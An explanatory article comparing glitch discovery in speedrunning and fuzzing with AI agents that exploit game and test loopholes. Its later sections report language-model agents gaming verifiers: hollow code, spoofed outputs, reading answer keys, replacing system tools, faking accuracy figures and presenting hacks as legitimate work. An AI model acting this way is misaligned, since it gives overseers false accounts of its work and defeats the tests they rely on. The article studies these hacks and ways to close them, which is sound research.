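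A fault that takes 5,000 years to appear on one machine will appear about once a year among 5,000 machines in constant use. Many users can therefore run into flaws that no single tester would find in a lifetime. This may be how a casual player found the crash in the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2* that experts had never reported.

Littlewood explains that debugging slows down because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures was 289 seconds after testers had dealt with 40 failures, and 1,054 seconds after 130. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold.

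Adams's study is old and covers one company. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny but notes that it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. Without that information, nobody can tell a rare fault from a fault in a program that hardly anyone runs. Discovery lags in speedrunning have the same problem. Some outside support comes from a NASA study, cited in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016), in which failure rates fell by a roughly constant factor from one fault to the next.

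### Estimating what nobody has found yet

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as a problem in ecology. A biologist who catches insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species the traps have missed. Each test input is like a captured insect, and its species is what the program does with that input, such as the path it takes through the code.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new species:

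chance of something new ≈ (species seen exactly once) ÷ (inputs tried so far)

If many species have turned up only once, the search is still finding rare ones and has probably missed others like them. A new species is unlikely once every species found so far has turned up hundreds of times.

Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on a program that reads image files. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about seven in a million that the next input will find a new path, or one new path for every 142,000 inputs. At AFL's speed, that meant a new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the expected wait for a new path had risen to about 15 minutes.

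A related formula estimates how many species are still missing. It divides the square of the number seen once by double the number seen twice. At 12 hours, AFL had seen 70 paths exactly twice, so the formula gave about 1,430 missing paths and a total of roughly 6,370. That total was too high. By the end of a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

Across six programs and a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing continued, but they could still fail to predict a breakthrough. Ten minutes into one run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. AFL builds new inputs from its earlier successes, so one success can lead it to a whole new region of the program. A glitch that gets a player into a new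 area of a game can do the same for a glitch hunter.

The estimates also apply only to inputs that the same fuzzer could produce. AFL tried 973 million inputs in that week without a crash, which suggests that AFL was unlikely to cause one soon. A different fuzzer might still crash the program on its first day.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects all such estimates for vulnerabilities, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because the statistics assume independent samples, which fuzzers don't provide. Some evidence supports the second objection. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a later study showing that, for fuzzers that learn from their own finds, existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs.

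Speedrunners couldn't make a Good–Turing estimate from their current records. They write down a glitch when someone first sees it, but they don't count how often it happens again or how many attempts players have made in total. The *Super Mario 64* upwarp is one of the few glitches they know to have occurred exactly once.

### The price of the next flaw

When a search slows down, researchers can add more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much this helps by running two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time. They simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded time of every discovery by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines share everything they find without any overhead.

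More machines can find the same flaws much faster. On one set of programs, 512 machines would need less than a minute to expose the vulnerabilities that a single machine had exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each additional flaw found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again. In Böhme and Falk's illustration, a company goes from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million and finds five new critical bugs in a month. An attacker would need at least 250 million to find five more in the next month.

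According to the waiting-time formula, a flaw's chance of discovery stays close to zero while the number of tries is far below 1/*p*, then climbs towards certainty once the search passes that point. If a program's flaws take 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 tries and so on, each doubling of the search finds about one more flaw. When Böhme and Falk simulated a thousand flaws spread out in roughly this way, the number found rose by about the same amount with each doubling.

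The result depends on that spread, so it doesn't hold if all the flaws are equally hard to find or if only one remains. Adams's faults don't quite fit the result either. Each class in that table takes about three times as long to appear as the next, but in all nine products the rarer class also contains more faults. Tripling the testing time would therefore uncover more new faults than the previous tripling did. Returns would still diminish, but less severely than Böhme and Falk found. The two studies counted different things in different software, so the amount of testing needed to find the next flaw probably varies a lot between programs.

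Böhme and Falk's own results varied across the six programs they tested with AFL. In three of them, even repeated doubling couldn't sustain a steady flow of new finds. In a fourth, the LibXML2 library, they saw an unexpected increase and extended the test to three months. The results formed two straight lines with different rates of discovery, instead of one.

Sharing discoveries also made a large difference. In a preliminary experiment, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries did little better than 32 that made no use of their discoveries. Speedrunning communities routinely share tricks, which probably saves them a lot of repeated work.

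Cornelius Aschermann, one of the security specialists Böhme and Falk asked about their findings, objected that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, and that better feedback or better ways of altering inputs can reduce the effort needed to find it by orders of magnitude. In the model, more machines increase *n*, while a better method increases *p*. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) makes a similar comparison with a mathematical model in which a simple fuzzer stops finding anything new after a few months, while other kinds of searcher are still finding flaws ten years later.

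Figures for how quickly fuzzers find bugs can make searching look easier than it is. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a median of five days for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually tests open-source programs. But the median includes only bugs that the service found. The average discovery lag of known glitches has the same bias, because it leaves out glitches that will take another twenty years to find.

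### What falling record times measure

Speedrunners log their records but not their attempts, and the records also show diminishing returns. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied 1,731 world records in 25 categories, covering every category with at least 50 records among the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com.

They found that improvements shrink as a power of the number of records so far. If *R*ₜ is the record time after *t* records, the average fit over the first 50 records is roughly

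ln(*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁) ≈ 0.083 × *t*^(−0.934)

In a typical category, the first improvement cuts the time by about 8%, the tenth by 1% and the fortieth by less than 0.3%. Individual improvements vary widely, and 95% of those at a given point should fall between about one-seventh of the typical size and seven times it.

In the long run, the formula's record times level off above zero if the exponent is below −1. If it is −1 or higher, they fall towards zero, which is impossible in a real game. The estimate of −0.934 is too close to −1 to tell which case applies, so the curve can't reliably predict the fastest possible time.

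The formula helped forecast the size of the next improvement. Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category and predicted the rest with an average error of 0.59%, compared with 0.77% from always predicting no improvement. On a measure that penalises large misses more heavily, the formula was only slightly better, with an error of 3.20% against 3.33%. A few big improvements caused most of that error, and none of the methods predicted them well.

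Some of those big improvements may have come from new glitches, but the data can't show this because leaderboards record times, not the reasons for them. A few categories also switched suddenly from slow to fast progress. Erdil and Sevilla left these trend breaks for others to study because there were too few to test a model.

They also show that records don't behave like repeated random tries at a fixed task. Suppose one attempt in ten would beat the current record. On average, only one attempt in twenty would beat the next one, so the wait would roughly double, and it would keep growing by a constant factor with each new record. In the real data, the waits between records stayed steady or grew slowly. Something must have offset the growing difficulty, perhaps more players, more practice or new tricks.

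*Super Mario Bros.* has a well-documented record, so we can separate some of these causes. The table lists selected Any% records.

| Date | Record | What helped the runner beat earlier times |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 4:57.693 | The Bullet Bill glitch |
| April 2016 | 4:57.260 | Known tricks, combined in one well-played run |
| October 2016 | 4:56.878 | The flagpole glitch |
| September 2018 | 4:55.913 | A wall clip in World 1-2 |
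| September 2023 | 4:54.631 | "Lightning 4-2" |
| 31 October 2026 | 4:54.299 | Better play in the last level |

Even when a record uses a new trick, the record's date doesn't show when runners found the trick. They had known of "Lightning 4-2" for years before a record run used it in 2023. Since then, better execution has cut the record by 0.332 seconds, or about 20 frames, all in the last level.

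The game's timing also hides small discoveries. In every level except the last, the game moves on only once every 21 frames, or about 0.35 seconds. A runner who arrives early has to wait for the interval to end, so a trick that saves 20 frames may not improve the record.

Players set the 2026 records through exceptional skill with the controller. In *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection*, Walker (2026) describes players changing direction on successive frames, and credits LeKukie's June record of 4:54.365 partly to an unusual way of holding the controller. Niftski reached 4:54.332 in August and 4:54.299 on 31 October.

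The best tool-assisted run under the same timing rules takes 4:54.265, so Niftski is two frames away from it. A faster one takes 4:54.032, but it relies on pressing left and right together, which the rules for human runners forbid. The 4:54.265 run, often called perfect, is perfect only for the tricks that players know, and a new glitch could lower the time. TechSpot's *We're just four frames away from the perfect Super Mario Bros. speedrun* (2026) says that hoping for an entirely new strategy "could just be wishful thinking", given how thoroughly runners have optimised the game.

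That may be right about faster strategies. But in early 2026, while runners were competing to save single frames, a TAS team achieved the first ACE that needed only that game, though it was too slow to affect the record. A flat record curve is good evidence that runners have saved nearly all the time they can with the tricks they know, but it doesn't show that the game has no undiscovered flaws.

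## What do AI agents find when they play games?

An AI agent that plays a video game searches the same kind of program as a speedrunner, and sometimes the same game. But speedrunners try to finish sooner, and researchers have mostly trained agents to score points. In some of the best-known cases of reward hacking, agents found ways to score points that had little to do with winning.

### Points without progress

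In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on this score, assuming that a high score would mean a well-driven race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone can score by completing the course normally.

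The game's code may have worked as its programmers intended, since reappearing targets are an ordinary feature. That would make the lagoon an exploit rather than a glitch, in the sense Ricksand borrowed from EZScape. Driving in a circle takes little skill, though it doesn't help win the race. OpenAI didn't say how long the agent trained or whether players already knew about the lagoon.

Two years later, an AI system found what seems to be a real bug. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents to maximise their scores in eight Atari games using an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. It makes 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network and has each copy play the game. It then shifts the network towards the 50 highest-scoring copies and repeats the process. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours.

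One of the games was *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops between the blocks of a pyramid. In one solution, the agent stopped trying to finish the level, waited until an enemy was right beside it, and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy gave it enough points to earn another, so it could do this over and over. The trick depended on the researchers letting each game continue after the agent lost a life, which they did so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives.

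In another solution, the agent completed the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know, the game didn't move on to the second level. Instead, the blocks began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out.

The bug was hard to find and repeat. The trained network got a high score in only 8 of 30 test games, which differed slightly in how they began. Eight scores of nearly a million and 22 low ones would average roughly 260,000, close to the 263,242 average of one of the three main training runs on this game. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so they almost certainly missed the bug. None of the three averaged more than 8,000 when the researchers tested the networks from the first two hours of training.

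Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* reports that players have reproduced the bug in tool-assisted speedruns. They step on certain blocks before the level changes, which makes the level's ending repeat indefinitely. It isn't clear whether any player knew about the bug before the agent triggered it.

The same training method did badly at some much simpler tasks. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, most runs produced an agent that dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and died when its oxygen ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think the method got stuck because this behaviour is easy to reach and scores far better than random play. Coming up for air probably lowers the score at first. A search that keeps only immediate improvements would then discard it, as it did the pot glitch in the earlier invented example.

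Kotaku also describes a program by the computer scientist Tom Murphy that played *Tetris* for points. It dropped pieces at random as fast as it could, because each one added a little to the score, and paused the game just before it would have lost. Every player knows about the pause button, but pausing forever doesn't help someone who wants to keep playing.

### Flaws in walls and physics

Krakovna's collection of reward hacks includes an agent that played the original *Sonic the Hedgehog* in a 2018 contest run by OpenAI. According to Kotaku, the agent's goal combined a high score with a fast finish, and it glitched through walls in the underwater levels while trying to move right, which speedrunners would call a clip. Kotaku doesn't say how long the agent trained or whether Sonic runners already used the clip. An agent that keeps pushing right will press against many walls at many different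 speeds, so it tests for clips fairly well even though nobody designed it to.

The collection also includes an older case from *NERO*, a research game in which robot armies evolved during a match. According to Kotaku, some robots evolved a wiggling movement that exploited an engine bug and carried them over walls players had built.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, recorded how much training such a discovery took. They trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point whenever they were all out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. Neither team earned points for using the boxes or ramps. Agents that strayed too far from the play area lost ten points, a penalty similar to a "No Out Of Bounds"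 rule.

| Games played in training | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, get onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
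| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The seekers' last trick, box surfing, works because an agent can push itself along whether or not it is touching the ground. If it stands on a box and holds on to it, the push moves the box as well. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the final stage, so box surfing surprised them. The world was new, so no community of players had searched it for glitches.

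Seekers needed nearly four times as much training to learn box surfing as to learn to use ramps. Box surfing has more steps, since a seeker has to bring a box to the ramp, climb up, move onto the box, grab it and steer. The seekers also had little use for it until the hiders locked the ramps away, because a free ramp got them into the shelter more easily. Even then, they needed another 270 million games. The standard setup ran about 132 million games in 34 hours, and at that rate the 380 million games before box surfing appeared would take roughly four days.

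The researchers normally randomized the layout of walls and objects in each game, and fewer stages also appeared when they reduced this variation. The agents may have had less to discover, like a player who repeats one route instead of trying many.

When the hiders locked the ramps, they also made a harder trick worth finding. Similarly, after Nintendo's updates to the *Ocarina of Time* remake removed Bottle Out of Bounds, runners began looking for another glitch within three days.

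### Language models against the clock

The agents described so far learned their games by playing them, but a language model may have read walkthroughs, wikis and speedrunning guides before it starts. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested how fast such models can reach a set goal in a game. The researchers, most of them at the AI evaluation company Patronus AI, chose ten games, including Mario and Pokémon titles, *Civilization* and *Wolfenstein 3D*. They also included similar but lesser-known open-source games, such as *SuperTux*, which resembles Mario, and *Tuxemon*, which resembles Pokémon.

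The benchmark has three settings. In live play, the model sees the current screen and chooses the next action or few actions. In the other two, it works more like a TAS maker. It writes or edits a complete list of button presses, the game replays the list, and the model reads back the frame on which it reached the goal. It repeats this, usually for 200 turns. The model starts from an existing run in one of these two settings and from nothing in the other.

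| Game and goal | Setting | Starting run | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon Blue*, first badge | Live play | None | 160,021 frames (Claude Opus 5) |
| *Pokémon Blue*, first badge | Editing a run | Claude Opus 5's live run | 24.4% faster (Kimi K3) |
| *Tuxemon*, first gym | Editing a run | 105,400 frames | 5.9% faster (GLM 5.3) |
| *SuperTux*, first level | Editing a run | 9,498 frames | 8,412 frames (GLM 5.3) |
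| *SuperTux*, first level | From nothing | None | 1,844 frames (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| *Super Mario Bros.*, whole game | Editing a run | 18,834 frames | 18,831 frames (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The human record for the first Pokémon badge is about 11 minutes (40,435 frames), while Claude Opus 5 took 44 minutes. In live play, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 79 minutes (283,474 frames) and Grok 4.6 about 133 (477,140 frames). The human time comes from a glitchless run, so glitches don't explain the gap. Even the best model lost a lot of time because its whole team was defeated twice.

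In *SuperTux*, the stronger models did worse when they were given a working run to start from. Eight of the eleven models finished the level without one, in 1,844 to 2,405 frames. When they started from a slow working run, none of the eleven got below 8,412 frames. Fujinuma and colleagues think that a model given a working run makes small improvements to it and keeps its route. But the slow run did help the other three models, which never finished the level without a starting run.

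The models did better when they could replay many more versions of a run in each turn. With these extra replays, GLM 5.2 started from a slow human run of the first level of *Super Mario Land* and came close to the human record of 37.6 seconds. Fujinuma and colleagues found that the number of replays affected the results more than the choice of model did.

GPT-5.6 Sol also received a full tool-assisted speedrun of *Super Mario Bros.* and saved three frames in 200 turns. The game moves to the next level only at 21-frame intervals, so the saving probably came in the last level. The original run dates from 2003 and people have since beaten it, so the improved version was not a record. In a second experiment, an agent merged two good runs into one that was 26 frames shorter than the faster of the two.

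The gap between Pokémon and *Tuxemon* might mean that models do better in games covered in their training data. Four of the eleven never reached the *Tuxemon* gym, and the models ranked differently in the two games. But the starting runs differed too. The Pokémon run contained the two blackouts, and Kimi K3 made its big improvement by avoiding one of them. The *Tuxemon* run followed a scripted route, which may have left less obvious waste to remove. Even after its improvement, Kimi K3 needed about 121,000 frames to reach the badge, three times the human record.

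Fujinuma and colleagues mention the ACE glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* as an example of the discoveries speedrunning involves, but they report no new glitch by any model. Their setup would make one hard to find. A model editing a run gets no image of the screen, and the feedback they describe is the finishing frame or a message that the run failed. If Mario sank halfway into a wall on one attempt, the feedback would show only that he didn't reach the goal. A human glitch hunter would have seen him in the wall and had a sign of a possible glitch.

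Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the best agents may now be closer to the human records, though they would still need a way to notice a near miss.

### Glitches that research setups leave out

Some AI systems couldn't find certain glitches however well they searched, because their version of the game lacked the glitches or their controls couldn't trigger them. Cook and colleagues give the example of AI competitions based on *Pac-Man* games. The original has a "kill screen", a late level that a bug makes unplayable. Agents in the competitions could never reach it because the organisers used their own reimplementation, which didn't have the bug.

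Researchers also simplify what an agent can do. The best programs for *Sokoban*, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, ignore the player and consider only how the boxes move. This makes the search easier but rules out any strange effects that the player's movement might cause. Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent that can open the settings menu, as speedrunners of *Resident Evil 7* do.

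An agent's timing can rule out glitches too. The AI Mario competition limits agents to 25 decisions a second, which is too slow for frame-perfect tricks such as the wall jump. The *Q\*bert* agent had even less control, since it chose an action only on every fourth frame. The bug it found must therefore tolerate fairly coarse timing. It would be a mistake to conclude from such agents that precise glitches are rare.

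Cook and colleagues tried to remove some of these limits. Their random search for the spike jump in *Celeste Tech Training* was one of three prototypes. For the first, they built the agent's controls into the game and programmed a spike jump by hand to show that the controls worked. They couldn't make reliable saved states, because a game on that platform can copy its own memory but not the state of the running program. They then ran their random search with Celia, an outside tool for making TASes.

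The third prototype searched frame by frame for unfamiliar situations. Cook and colleagues reported no new glitches from it in the three games they tried.

Companies already use automated agents to test games, but testers and speedrunners care about different flaws. Testers look for faults that would spoil the game for ordinary players. Cook and colleagues point out that a tester could reasonably ignore a glitch that saves a runner two seconds, because it might never bother anyone else.

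Noticing a flaw is a separate skill from triggering one. *GlitchBench* (2024), which Fujinuma and colleagues cite, tests whether a model can identify what is wrong in images from games. A model that did well at this could help a glitch hunter by flagging a truck that has sunk into the ground. It would miss a glitch like SRM in *Ocarina of Time* when the glitch overwrites something in memory without changing the picture.

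Cook and colleagues also suggest glitch-hunting competitions. An agent could have a fixed time to find as many known glitches as possible, or organisers could offer a bounty for any new way past a certain obstacle. The first format would be easier to score, but an agent that did well might only be good at finding the kinds of glitches people already know.

### Fast driving and missed shortcuts in *Trackmania*

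In the racing game *Trackmania*, hobbyists have trained agents to finish quickly rather than to score points since at least 2017. Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I*, a history of these projects up to early 2024, describes an agent that the YouTuber Yosh called unbeatable. Yosh couldn't beat it on any of the three tracks used to train it. Other players quickly found shortcuts on all three, because the tracks had no checkpoints between the start and the finish.

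Even so, the agent drove extremely well. Wirtual, who had spent over ten thousand hours on the game, tried to beat the agent on the simplest track without using a shortcut. It took more than ten hours of attempts to finish in 28.98 seconds, just ahead of the agent's 29.00.

The agent may have missed the shortcuts because of how its trainer rewarded it. Many *Trackmania* projects reward an agent for progress along a reference route, which gives it feedback long before it can finish a lap. But an agent that leaves the route to look for a shortcut stops earning reward. If Yosh's reward worked similarly, training would have encouraged the agent to stay on the road, while the players cared only about their finishing time.

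Yosh's agent also had trouble with the "neo-slide", a well-known technique for keeping speed through a corner. The driver steers fully, lets go for a split second, then steers again while braking. Yosh thought the agent had almost certainly done this by accident during hundreds of hours of training. But a badly executed neo-slide is slower than taking the corner normally, so nothing encouraged the agent to keep trying.

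Yosh therefore gave it a large reward for any neo-slide, whether or not the slide helped. Once the agent had mastered neo-slides, Yosh removed the reward, and the agent gradually stopped sliding except where it saved time. This resembles the "hidden gain" that Groß and colleagues proposed for routing, and it has the same limitation, since Yosh could reward the neo-slide only because players had already discovered it.

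Another project, Linesight, trained an agent on a heavily contested track called *Hockolicious*. After 80 hours with the game running at nine times normal speed, the agent finished in 54.06 seconds, a time human players had needed six years to reach. According to its documentation, Linesight has since beaten ten of twelve "prestigious world records" on the game's official tracks. Its runs count as tool-assisted, so they cannot be submitted to the official leaderboards.

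### Has AI found a new speedrun glitch?

There is no known first-hand account of an AI system finding a new glitch that makes a speedrun faster. The *Q\*bert* bug comes close, and the researchers who trained the agent described it themselves, but it raises the score and stops the game from advancing.

The most detailed report of an agent finding a way to save time is second-hand. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania's untouchable record* covers Yosh's attempt on A01, the game's first track, where the human record was 23.79 seconds. After hundreds of hours of training, the agent got down to 23.75. It could change its inputs only 20 times a second, which wasn't often enough to hold the best angle in a drift, so Yosh added a helper program to hold the angle, and the time fell to 23.72.

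Yosh then used brute-force search, as some TAS makers do, to investigate oddities that the agent couldn't work out for itself. The search revealed a slightly misaligned seam in the road that can bounce the car upwards, letting it begin a downhill jump earlier. The final time was 23.64 seconds. If Dexerto's account is right, the agent drove the run, but a person found the flaw using a separate search.

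The blog post *AI - The Death of Human Discovery In Speedrunning?* tells a similar story about Linesight's agent, based on the writer's recollection of a video about the project. If that recollection is right, the agent found shortcuts within hours that had taken players up to twenty years to find. It also found a faster route on the track A02 that no player had found. The shortcuts would be rediscoveries, and the faster route may not have involved a glitch.

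A better-documented case from October 2026 involves no new glitch. *ThorWeb's NES Tetris "Mode B" in 00:36.789* (ThorWeb, 2026) is a TAS submission to TASVideos that is six frames faster than the published run from 2020. ThorWeb used language models to help analyse the game's machine code, along with emulator-based search and several mathematical methods, not all of which contributed to the result.

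The first 1,671 frames of the run are the same as before. After that, ThorWeb presses buttons at slightly different times, which changes the random numbers that decide the next pieces. The last L-shaped piece appears five frames earlier and takes one less frame to place. The run worked twice from start to finish in an emulator, though ThorWeb hasn't tried it on a real console. TAS makers have long manipulated random numbers in this way, so the language models helped improve a known kind of trick.

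Searching a game's code might suit AI systems better than playing the game. In *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, Takahashi (July 2026) reported Fiedler's warning that AI can now find security bugs in game code. The same mistake can cause both a security bug and a speedrun glitch, as with SRM, but a runner also has to be able to trigger the glitch with a controller.

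No confirmed speedrun glitch seems to have come from an AI system reading reconstructed code so far. Agents that reconstruct games are usually trying to reproduce the code, not find glitches in it. Lewis, for example, has left Claude running unattended for more than eight hours, but in each attempt the model tries to reproduce one function and stops before the next attempt begins. Ganondoor exists because two transitions, each harmless alone, can overlap. An agent that sees one function at a time could copy both perfectly and have no reason to suspect a glitch.

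## Which loopholes do language-model agents use?

Researchers have used two main methods to catalogue the loopholes that language-model agents use. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, told agents to look for loopholes, much as glitch hunters set out to break a game. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave agents ordinary tasks and counted how often they cheated without being asked to. Further cases come from organisations that were measuring models' abilities and noticed that some of the good scores came from loopholes.

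### Agents told to find a way past the tests

Bercovich and colleagues took their tasks from five public benchmarks in which an agent controls a computer by typing commands. A task might be to write a script, set up a service or train a small model. Each task has a verifier, a set of automatic tests that check whether the agent succeeded. While reviewing tasks for one such benchmark, the researchers had noticed that an agent could pass more than 15% of the verifiers without solving the task as intended.

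They then added an instruction to 1,860 tasks, telling the agent to look for ways to pass without doing the intended work. In more than 40,000 attempts, the agent hacked 395 of the tasks at least once. The researchers searched those 395 more thoroughly, using three models, and confirmed that 331 were hackable, or about 18% of the original 1,860.

The true share is probably higher, because the first stage averaged a little over 20 attempts per task. If agents find a loophole once in a hundred attempts, the waiting-time formula given earlier implies that a search of that length would miss it about four times out of five.

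The dataset includes every attempt from the second stage.

| Model | Hacks | Honest solutions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,119 (45%) | 1,027 (42%) | 316 (13%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,495 (69%) | 38 (2%) | 630 (29%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,018 (61%) | 151 (9%) | 495 (30%) |
| All three | 3,632 (58%) | 1,216 (19%) | 1,441 (23%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42% of its attempts, even though its instructions were to look for another way. It may have been less willing to cheat, or it may have found the honest solution easier than the other models did.

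Bercovich and colleagues gave each hack one or more of eleven labels. The percentages below are shares of the 3,632 hacks and add up to more than 100% because the average hack has 1.8 labels.

| Label | What the agent did | Hacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | Passed the tests with a program that has no real logic | 2,243 | 62% |
| Output spoofing | Made up the expected output without computing it | 1,071 | 29% |
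| Constraint loophole | Kept to the letter of the task but not its intent | 849 | 23% |
| Structural extraction | Read the verifier's code or an answer key | 529 | 15% |
| Binary hijacking | Replaced or altered system tools or standard code | 428 | 12% |
| Algorithmic simplification | Used a trivial method that happened to pass | 339 | 9% |
| Mutable input tampering | Changed shared data through a side route | 322 | 9% |
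| Keyword gaming | Added unused code to satisfy a check of the program's text | 312 | 9% |
| Metric spoofing | Manipulated a timer, counter or score | 236 | 6% |
| Security downgrading | Weakened security while reporting that it met the requirements | 80 | 2% |
| Deceptive rationalization | Presented the hack as legitimate work | 38 | 1% |

The two most common labels are for fake work. Only 15% of the hacks are labeled as reading the verifier or an answer key, so in most cases the agent seems to have guessed what the tests would check, perhaps from the task description.

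Agents replaced system tools more often than they manipulated a timer or counter, even though replacing a system tool takes more skill than most of the other methods, so technical difficulty doesn't explain which labels are rare. Opportunity probably matters a lot, since an agent can fake a timing result only if the verifier measures time, but Bercovich and colleagues don't report how many tasks offered each opportunity. The rarest label, deceptive rationalization, concerns how the agent described its work rather than how it got past the tests.

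An agent that has passed with a hollow program also has no reason to look for other loopholes, so these counts cover only the methods that agents settled on. A speedrunning community would go on to record the second and third ways through the same wall.

### Agents that nobody asked to cheat

Thaman tested 13 models on four families of tasks: preparing data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through a service's logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps. An agent got either a single step or a chain of up to seven tasks, in which later tasks depended on earlier results. Its instructions were only to complete the task, and an honest solution was always possible.

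A program recorded every command the agent ran and every file it read or changed. Fixed rules then flagged the exploits. Thaman scored honesty separately from correctness, so an agent could get the right answer and still count as having cheated. In one log task, the honest method takes about eight actions. OpenAI's o3 model found the answers in a file that the grader used and copied them in two actions.

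DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the code that checked submissions and found that the checker looked for a model file but never opened it. It then submitted an empty file with made-up but plausible accuracy figures.

Thaman made a standard and a hard version of each task. The hard version had more data, more distractions or tighter limits, but the same opportunities to cheat.

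| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
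| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the hard tasks. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 actions on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. Thaman concludes that agents turn to exploits when the honest solution is much longer than the shortcut.

The best evidence in the study on what makes a model cheat is the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both started from the same network, pretrained on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%).

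The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also cheated more often. General ability is unlikely to be the main cause, because Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks and never cheated on the standard ones.

The samples were small, since a single run could cost between $5 and $50. Thaman's description implies about 275 scored runs per model, so V3's overall rate of 0.6% would be one or two runs. Yet V3 has a rate above zero in all four task families, which would take at least four runs. The figures for single families are therefore weak evidence, but the overall gap between V3 and R1-Zero is far too large to come from rounding.

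The most common exploit, at 31%, was sequence manipulation, in which the agent skips a required step and fakes its result. Leakage, in which the agent takes the answer from files outside the intended task, made up 24%, and tampering with the evaluation made up 19%. The other categories were exploiting a weak output check, tailoring a program to the visible tests, and disrupting the evaluation so that it gives no bad score.

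Exploit rates also rose with the length of the chain, and jumped at five steps. If each step simply offered one more chance to cheat, the rate should rise steadily. Thaman attributes the jump to the design of the tasks, in which the fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check.

### Closing loopholes

Thaman also tested four ways of making the environment harder to exploit, first separately and then together.

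| Change to the environment | Exploit rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Vary file names or codes from run to run | 5.2% | 20% |
| Check that the agent really did each step | 4.4% | 32% |
| Remove files that the task doesn't require | 4.1% | 37% |
| Run the grader where the agent can't reach it, with stricter checks | 3.8% | 42% |
| All four | 0.8% | 88% |

The agents completed 82.8% of tasks with all four changes and 83.2% without them. Thaman modelled the unprotected version on public benchmarks that keep their tests where the agent can read them, and says it was not unusually weak.

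The separate reductions add up to more than 100%, so some of the changes must have blocked the same exploits. Thaman doesn't break down the remaining 0.8% by type, so it's unclear whether agents that lost one exploit switched to another. In the log task, at least, o3 didn't switch but solved the task honestly once it couldn't reach the grader's file.

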